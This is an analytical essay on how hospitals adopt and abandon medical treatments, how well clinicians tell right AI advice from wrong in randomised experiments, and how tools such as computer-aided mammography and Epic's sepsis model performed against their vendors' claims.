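A hospital's death rate reflects both the good treatments it missed and the bad ones it avoided. Skinner and Staiger used Medicare records of 2.8 million heart-attack patients from 1986 to 2004. They ranked hospitals by how much they used three effective treatments in 1994–95: aspirin, beta blockers, and reopening the blocked artery within 12 hours. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, one-year survival was 2.7 percentage points lower in the slowest fifth of hospitals than in the fastest, a gap equal to nearly a third of the improvement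 in survival over the period. If slow adoption accounted for all of the gap, about 15,000 of the roughly 560,000 patients in the slowest group died within a year because of it.

Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap. Major teaching hospitals made up 45% of the fastest group and 6% of the slowest. But multiplying the effects measured in trials by the differences in use gives a predicted gap of 3.9 points, so the three treatments are enough to account for what Skinner and Staiger observed. The results at hospitals that changed speed also fit this explanation. Survival improved by 5.5 points over about nine years at hospitals that went from the slowest fifth in the 1990s to the fastest fifth with drug-eluting stents, but by only 1.5 points at those that went the other way.

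A small difference in how fast hospitals adopt new practices can leave the slower ones many years behind. In Skinner and Staiger's model, medicine improves by the same amount each year, and each hospital closes a share p of the gap between its own practice and the best available. The gap stops changing once the hospital catches up each year by as much as medicine advances, which leaves it (1 − p)/p years behind. A hospital that closes 20% of the gap each year stays 4 years behind, and one that closes 5% stays 19 years behind. The actual gap between the fastest and slowest groups was roughly five to ten years.

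Skinner and Staiger then added three treatments with weaker support: lidocaine, late artery-opening procedures and bypass surgery. Lidocaine, another drug for preventing dangerous heart rhythms, looked promising in the early 1980s, but by the end of the decade experts agreed that it could increase deaths in uncomplicated heart attacks. With these treatments included, hospitals differed in two separate ways. Some were "smart", meaning quick to use the most effective drugs, and some were "aggressive", meaning quick to use procedures and heavy users of lidocaine. Dividing beta blocker use by lidocaine use gives a rough measure of selectivity.

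| Hospitals, 1994–95 | Patients given beta blockers | Patients given lidocaine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most "smart" fifth | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Least "smart" fifth | 31% | 21% | 1.5 |
| Most "aggressive" fifth | 41% | 32% | 1.3 |
| Least "aggressive" fifth | 51% | 11% | 4.6 |

These ratios partly reflect how Skinner and Staiger sorted the hospitals, but they show two kinds of slowness. Hospitals that were slow to adopt good drugs gave slightly more lidocaine than quick adopters, so their delay did not separate good drugs from bad ones. The most selective hospitals were those that were slow to adopt procedures.

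Even so, selective hospitals did not always have better survival. Survival was 2.6 points higher in the most "smart" fifth of hospitals than in the least, but it was also 0.9 points higher in the most "aggressive" fifth than in the least. The most aggressive hospitals gave more lidocaine, but they also reopened blocked arteries within 12 hours in 26% of patients, compared with 12% at the least aggressive. Enough new heart-attack treatments worked at that time that even fairly indiscriminate use of them was better than restraint.

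Skinner and Staiger mention another reason to doubt that the slow hospitals were weighing the evidence. The American states that were slow to use beta blockers around 2000 tended to be those whose farmers had been slow to plant hybrid corn in the 1930s, and a judgement about beta blockers can't explain that pattern.

### Whether better evidence brings faster spread

German hospitals may generally use a new technology unless a national committee excludes it, and insurers may pay extra for it without proof that it works. This leaves most of the choice to hospitals and their doctors. Dreger, Eckhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of innovative medical technologies in German inpatient care*, compared the spread of 21 technologies between 2005 and 2017 with the randomised trials available each year. They called a technology widespread once doctors used it in more than 16% of the cases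 where they could have.

For 16 of the 21 technologies, there was no relevant trial of acceptable quality when hospitals began using them. By the end of the period, six had supportive trial evidence, and four of those had become widespread. The other 15 had negative, conflicting, limited or no evidence, and nine of those had become widespread. The hospitals' selectivity was therefore 67% divided by 60%, or about 1.1, meaning that technologies with supportive evidence were only slightly more likely to become widespread. The numbers are small, and a technology without trials may still work. But if German doctors were relying on some other sign of quality, it did little to steer them toward the technologies that trials supported.

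Dreger and colleagues also report that technologies without supportive evidence were used in an average of 46,565 cases each, against 12,822 for those with it. A few very common technologies pull up the first average, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. The medians are 10,077 and 12,101 respectively. Individual examples are more worrying. Drug-coated balloons for abdominal arteries went from three cases in 2008 to a total of 18,318 by 2017 without a randomised trial. A fluorescent technique for bladder surgery had good evidence a year before it came into use, but never became widespread.

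Doctors may believe they are following evidence when they are not. In interviews reviewed by *Surgeon views regarding the adoption of a novel surgical innovation*, surgeons' most common reason for adopting an innovation was better results for patients, though some said the improvement might only be perceived. The surgeons had learned about innovations from colleagues, conferences and prominent specialists as well as from journals.

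An insurer can limit the use of a treatment until there is good evidence for it. In 2005 the FDA allowed the Wingspan stent, which widens narrowed arteries in the brain, on the basis of one uncontrolled study. Medicare announced in 2006 that it would pay for the procedure only within a randomised trial, and kept this rule despite the manufacturer's objections. In the trial's results, published in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those who received only medical treatment. Prasad and Ioannidis report that only a few hundred Americans had received the device by then, and believe that the rule protected thousands. This strategic delay helped to produce the evidence that Medicare was waiting for.

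### Slow to stop

The habits that make a hospital slow to adopt new treatments can also make it slow to drop old ones. A hospital that adopts a harmful treatment five years late and drops it five years late exposes its patients for as long as any other hospital does. Delay shortens the exposure only if evidence of harm appears before the hospital adopts the treatment, or if the hospital is quicker to drop the treatment than it was to adopt it.

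American intensive care units did not quickly give up tight blood-sugar control. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) studied 353,464 patients in 113 units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had first-day readings in the tight range, many of them presumably without special effort. After the trial, that share grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter, which would bring it to about 28% by NICE-SUGAR. In the nearly four years after NICE-SUGAR, the share did not fall. Episodes of low blood sugar dropped by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so clinicians had apparently learned of the result and become more careful without giving up the practice.

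Most American patients were therefore spared for seven years because clinicians were slow to adopt the practice, but the rest were still exposed after the harm was known because clinicians were also slow to abandon it. Lidocaine followed a similar course. About a fifth of heart-attack patients were still getting it in 1994–95, about five years after experts had turned against it. In Germany, use of citrate to prevent clotting during dialysis kept rising after a negative trial in 2013.

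Prasad and Ioannidis argue that money and professional interests make medical practices harder to abandon. Their main example is stenting for stable chest pain. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that routine stenting was no better than starting with drugs. Stenting fell by 13% nationally in the following month, but by 2010 it had returned to its earlier level. Its defenders criticised the trial's design, and several later analyses funded by industry or written by cardiologists reported a benefit by including patients with a different condition. Prasad and Ioannidis expect costly procedures to lose supporters as insurers move from paying for each service to paying a fixed sum for each course of treatment.

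The stenting figures fit this argument but can't prove it, because the same doctors may have sincerely believed in the procedure. Blood-sugar control shows that a practice can persist without much profit. In Wachter's hospital, each measurement took a nurse seven minutes, and a nurse with two patients on the protocol spent about two hours of a 12-hour shift on it. Prasad and Ioannidis had suggested that such a cumbersome practice might be easy to give up.

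Some treatments do disappear quickly. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* reports that a London hospital reduced its use of steroids for septic shock after a negative trial. The hospital also stopped using activated protein C, another septic-shock drug, when a trial failed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Haslam and colleagues describe a similar case, olaratumab, a drug for soft-tissue cancers. It won early approval in 2016 after a small trial, and thousands of patients received it. Its maker took it off the market after a larger trial found no survival benefit in 2019. One company could end the use of each withdrawn drug everywhere, as the maker of an AI program also could, but nobody can withdraw a practice such as a blood-sugar target in this way.

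When no supplier can act to end a medical practice, somebody else usually has to work to end it. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 publications on abandoning practices and found that active efforts to change what clinicians do were the most likely to succeed. Only two of the publications discussed how to keep an abandoned practice from coming back, as stenting did.

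### Cases chosen for how they ended

The beta blocker and CAST cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often delay helps. They do rule out the simplest version of the filter, in which delay holds back only bad treatments, because good and bad treatments both spread slowly in some cases and quickly in others.

The record is also biased against finding that professional resistance keeps out bad practices. If doctors ignore a harmful treatment from the start, nobody has much reason to pay for a large trial of it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues could not have listed such a treatment, because they required proof of use, and Dreger and colleagues considered only technologies for which more than ten hospitals had sought extra payment. Both studies therefore omit the harmful treatments that doctors ignored from the start, and nobody knows how many there were.

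Whether a study counts a medical practice as good or bad can depend on when the study was done. REDUCE-AMI, a 2024 trial of about 5,000 patients, found that beta blockers did not reduce deaths or further heart attacks in people whose hearts still pumped normally after a heart attack. These patients had modern treatment that didn't exist in the early 1980s, so the result doesn't mean that hospitals slow to adopt beta blockers in 1995 were right.

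Skinner and Staiger's survival gap is the strongest evidence here, because it reflects every treatment the hospitals gave, including harmful ones that the slow hospitals may have avoided. But it comes from a period when new heart-attack treatments were unusually successful. New practices in intensive care had a worse record. The London hospital tracked six practices for septic shock between 2005 and 2013, and later trials undercut three of them: tight blood-sugar control, steroids and activated protein C. The other three, which were prompt antibiotics, early blood tests for lactate and gentler ventilation, held up. A unit that delayed all six would have avoided the failures, but its patients would also have waited longer for antibiotics.

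## Experiments on whether clinicians can tell good AI advice from bad

Clinicians can filter out bad AI advice only if they can tell it from good advice. In the 1980s, doctors kept giving harmful heart-rhythm drugs partly because they couldn't see the harm while treating patients. AI advice could pose the same problem many times a day. Hospital records rarely show how well clinicians judge the advice, because often nobody finds out whether the program or the doctor was right. Researchers therefore test clinicians on cases with known answers.

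In the usual experiment, clinicians judge written cases or medical images without AI advice, with correct advice, and with wrong advice. The wrong advice may be a program's own mistakes or errors planted by the researchers. Clinicians can err by accepting wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance, or by rejecting correct advice, which it calls under-reliance. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, and algorithm aversion leads to under-reliance. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to distrust a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate than people.

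For individual advice, selectivity is the share of correct advice accepted divided by the share of wrong advice accepted. The same calculation works for a judge who overrides a risk score. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Clinician | Accepts, of 100 right pieces of advice | Accepts, of 100 wrong pieces | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| Trusting | 95 | 95 | 1 |
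| Dismissive | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Demanding | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The demanding clinician is the most selective, but that isn't always best for patients. If the program is right 90% of the time, then for every 1,000 pieces of advice, the demanding clinician rejects 90 that are wrong and 360 that are right, while the careful clinician rejects 70 that are wrong and 90 that are right.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

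*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had already completed a course of 20 hours on AI, part of which taught them to judge a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians were given unaltered suggestions, and the other half were given suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

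*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case.

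Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include three cases with unaltered advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the other three, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice made physicians perform worse than no advice would have. It also can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took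 it.

Trials with unaltered advice have had more favourable results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it.

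In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and point out disagreements. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources. Those who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own averaged 85%, a gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15), and those who saw it afterwards averaged 82%, a gain of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than either group that used it.

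Among clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These changes depend on both the clinicians' judgement and how often GPT-4 was right.

The trial also found that an AI's second opinion may not be independent of the clinician's, which matters because an AI that repeats a clinician's mistake gives the clinician no reason to reconsider it. In a sample of cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answer.

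### Reasons, lists and citations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could better spot an AI model's errors if they were shown the basis for its predictions. The 457 clinicians, from 13 American states, assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to Bihorac, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did not improve accuracy statistically significantly. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

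Language models can explain their answers in words, which might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place, and its first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the output format.

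| What radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% interval) | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

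The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, and the figures for the list refer to its first entry. Selectivity was about 3 for the single diagnosis and for step-by-step reasoning, but close to 1 for the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing options discourages radiologists from thinking of others.

The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw only a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant when the researchers compared only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three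 formats or wrong in all three.

Citations raise a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% (67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6% (80.0 to 85.2). The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again.

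When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time. These rates varied widely with how physicians judged the citations. Physicians who saw no support in the cited passages gave up a right answer in only 2 of 25 cases, but those who thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer did so in 15 of 23. Physicians did not reliably notice when a passage concerned the right disease but did not establish the answer. The samples are small, and because the physicians rated the citations themselves, the study can't prove that the citations changed their minds.

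### Selectivity in three experiments

Two other experiments give enough detail to calculate selectivity. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each saw 21 short cases, 10 with right recommendations and 11 with wrong ones. Participants accepted 568 of 680 right recommendations and 374 of 748 wrong ones, or half, even though they rated the wrong ones as less trustworthy on average.

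Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists rarely changed their minds, switching in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 82 of the 569 where they were right and the AI was wrong.

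| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Selectivity | Right advice rejected for each wrong piece rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Küper and colleagues | 10% | 14% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Chanda and colleagues, all answers | 64% | 35% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Same, physician saw a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Same, physician saw no supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 4.3 | 1.4 |

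The rows for Küper and Chanda include only disagreements in which either the doctor or the AI was right. Choudhury and colleagues did not record what participants thought before seeing the advice, so their acceptance rates include cases where a participant would have reached the same answer without the advice.

The dermatologists in Küper's experiment did slightly worse than if they had switched answers at random. On a broader measure, they relied very slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by only about 1 point, and only because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

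A doctor's veto may not be worthwhile even when selectivity is well above 1. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements counted here, so physicians who always adopted its answer would have scored about 87.5%, 5 points more than they actually scored. The physicians rejected 31 wrong answers, but also 61 right ones. In Choudhury's experiment, where most of the advice was wrong, a similar selectivity did much more good. Whether clinicians' scepticism protects patients therefore depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how well they recognise its errors.

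### Whether sceptics reject the right things

Roughly three-quarters of earlier studies on algorithm aversion found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics. This aversion may depend on how the advice looks. In a randomised study, hospital internists adopted consultation advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026)).

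Comparing two groups of doctors suggests that scepticism mostly reduces how much advice they accept. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment accepted less than half as much wrong advice as the physicians using CORA, but also less than a sixth as much right advice. The tasks were very different, though, since the dermatologists looked at pictures and the physicians using CORA read questions and sources.

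Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. In Choudhury's study, participants who were keener to use AI generally gave its recommendations higher trust ratings, but there was no clear sign that either keen or reluctant participants were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations. This analysis was exploratory, used a small sample, and measured trust ratings rather than decisions to accept or reject recommendations.

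Medical knowledge also helped clinicians in older experiments, but even very experienced ones often erred when the AI was wrong. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Both groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right. In an earlier survey of 50 family doctors assessing skin lesions, only about 10% correctly rejected a wrong AI diagnosis, and those who knew more dermatology did better (*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*).

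But experts also reject more good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professor-level ear specialists rejected 34% of the advice that contradicted them, about twice the rate for senior residents. The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the advice, and the senior residents in 14 of 30. The professors' rejections were no more accurate than the residents', although these numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the professors' extra scepticism.

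In a 2023 study of radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues offered an explanation for results like these. The radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated a prediction as separate evidence, although it often reflected features of the image they had already seen. A radiologist who makes both errors can hold too firmly to a reading when the prediction differs from it, and can become overconfident when the two match.

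Scepticism worked best when something specific about the advice prompted it. When physicians found no support in CORA's citations, they were relying on the kind of informative signal that Sah and Stiglitz's threshold model requires, and their selectivity was 4.3. They were much less selective when an irrelevant passage looked like support. General distrust of AI would have made them reject more of those answers, but also more of the correct ones.

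### Learning from patients who recover

Clinicians who can't recognise bad advice immediately might still discover a tool's weaknesses by seeing what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

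In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the sensitive group and 51 for the others, when the correct answer for both was 50. Their attitudes to AI, measured with a questionnaire, did not significantly affect how closely they followed the labels.

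Following the AI's advice made it look more accurate than it was. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because fewer of the others received the drug. A physician who compared the two groups without accounting for treatment would have concluded that the AI's labels were correct. Doctors who use AI to decide whom to treat or test could have the same problem, because they may never learn what would have happened to the patients they didn't treat or test.

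The second experiment removed this difference in recovery, since 70% of all patients recovered with or without the drug. Physicians still treated the "sensitive" group about twice as often and rated the useless drug 67.6 for them and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a classification may be reasonable for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease. But the physicians had the information to discover both mistakes and did not use it well.

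Immediate feedback didn't seem to help participants spot errors in Choudhury's experiment either. Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 50% of wrong recommendations overall. The later cases may have been harder, which could explain the higher overall rate.

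Experience could also make clinicians trust a tool too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a tool make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether clinicians can learn, over months of use, a tool's particular weaknesses, such as poor results on portable X-rays. Physicians often don't find out whether their diagnoses were right, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* points out, so they may have less opportunity to learn at work than the participants did.

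### From written cases to real clinics

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A doctor with a real patient can repeat an examination, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose an error. The doctor may also be tired and short of time, which would make errors easier to miss. The participants were volunteers, and the experiments by Choudhury and Vinas recruited theirs through online panels and relied on their word that they were clinicians.

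One trial in working clinics found no sign that doctors copied what an AI gave them. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and a classification program could not reliably tell the specialists' notes from those written after consultations without the chatbot's help (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). But the notes could also have been this similar if the specialists had ignored good advice, and the comparison did not test whether they would catch a serious mistake.

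The experiments also contain far more errors than a useful tool would make, because researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them. Half of the advice was wrong in some of the cases that Qazi and Choudhury gave participants. Frequent errors may make clinicians more suspicious of the advice. With a tool that is nearly always right, they could miss a larger share of the errors, but they might also reject less of the good advice.

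If clinicians using a tool that is right 95% of the time rejected good and bad advice at the same rates as those in Choudhury's experiment, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would reject 25 of the 50 wrong ones and about 156 of the 950 right ones. That is about six good recommendations rejected for every bad one. However, rejecting a good recommendation does no harm if the clinician reaches the right answer anyway, and one bad recommendation may do more damage than six good ones would prevent.

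Better models make this trade-off worse for clinicians who keep the same habits. CORA correctly answered about 87% of the questions in the wider pool with the model the physicians used, and 93% with GPT-5. Physicians who disagreed with the newer version would therefore be wrong more often.

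## AI tools that hospitals bought

Clinicians judge an AI program one piece of advice at a time, but a hospital can reject the whole program before clinicians use it. Its managers can read the trials, test the program on the hospital's own records without showing clinicians the results, or ask other hospitals about it. Older tools provide the best evidence of how well hospitals have screened programs, because researchers have had years to test them. Two that spread widely in the United States, computer-aided detection for mammograms and a warning score for sepsis, performed much worse than buyers had been led to expect.

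### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist can look at them again. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Fenton and colleagues (2013) found that the share of Medicare patients' screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006.

In a 2001 study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists read 12,860 screening mammograms first without computer-aided detection (CAD) and then with it. With CAD, they found 49 cancers instead of 41 and called back 7.7% of the women for more tests instead of 6.5%. A careful purchasing committee could have approved CAD on those figures. But in this study design, the second reading could only add to the cancers found in the first. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who knows that the software will follow may search less carefully at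 first.

Larger studies of ordinary practice found no gain in accuracy. Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before CAD and 87.2% after, a difference of about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 such women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, and the share of cancers found did not change significantly. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms read with and without CAD. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and false alarms were about equally common.

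The FDA, Medicare and each hospital could have stopped CAD, but a hospital that tested it locally would probably have learned nothing. A centre that reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year sees roughly 50 cancers, so a difference of two percentage points in detection is one cancer a year. Researchers could find the problem only by pooling records from many sites that were already using CAD. The findings had little effect on payment. Medicare paid a separate fee for CAD for nearly a decade after the 2007 study, then folded it into the fee for the mammogram.

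### A sepsis score that came with the records

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

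A hospital that already had Epic's software needed no new supplier, and the model had no FDA clearance, so the decision rested mostly with the hospital. The news outlet STAT found that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. The University of Michigan's hospital received a credit of $440,000, according to University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018), although the award covered many kinds of improvement and may have had nothing to do with sepsis. The programme still exists, and one Louisiana health system received $755,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026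 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

Epic's own evidence came from three sites, where the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using the model, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation that put its AUROC at 0.63. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

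In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the evaluation, explained that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan's team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, but Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

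### How the answer leaked into the question

Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in old records the prescription is a strong sign that the patient had it. A model that learns this rule looks accurate when its developers test it on more old records. On the ward, though, the prescription appears only after a doctor suspects an infection, when the warning is no longer needed. Statisticians call this leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the data used to predict it.

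In real use, the input arrives too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor write, less exactly, that it would not be available. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, where 4.9% of patients developed sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

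| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was right about as often as picking a patient at random, since 5% of all patients had sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the last row describes the situation in which a warning could have helped most patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that the data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

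This fault was much easier to find than CAD's. The hospital's records already contained the scores, the time of every order and what happened to each patient. A hospital could have run the model silently for a few months and made the same comparison before any nurse received an alert. A short delay for that test would have been very useful, but even a long delay would have left the leak undiscovered if it was spent on contracts.

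The model also performed poorly in other outside tests, though its performance varied by site. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 11 sites in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In one of the studies, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The review also covered other predictive models that Epic supplies with its software.

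| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic supplied all five models through the same software. The deterioration score performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, while the end-of-life, sepsis and missed-appointment models each scored more than a tenth of a point below Epic's figures. A hospital that trusted all of Epic's figures, or distrusted them all equally, could not have known which models would perform as reported.

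### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. On scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This suggests that thin records early in a hospital stay do not fully explain the first version's failure.

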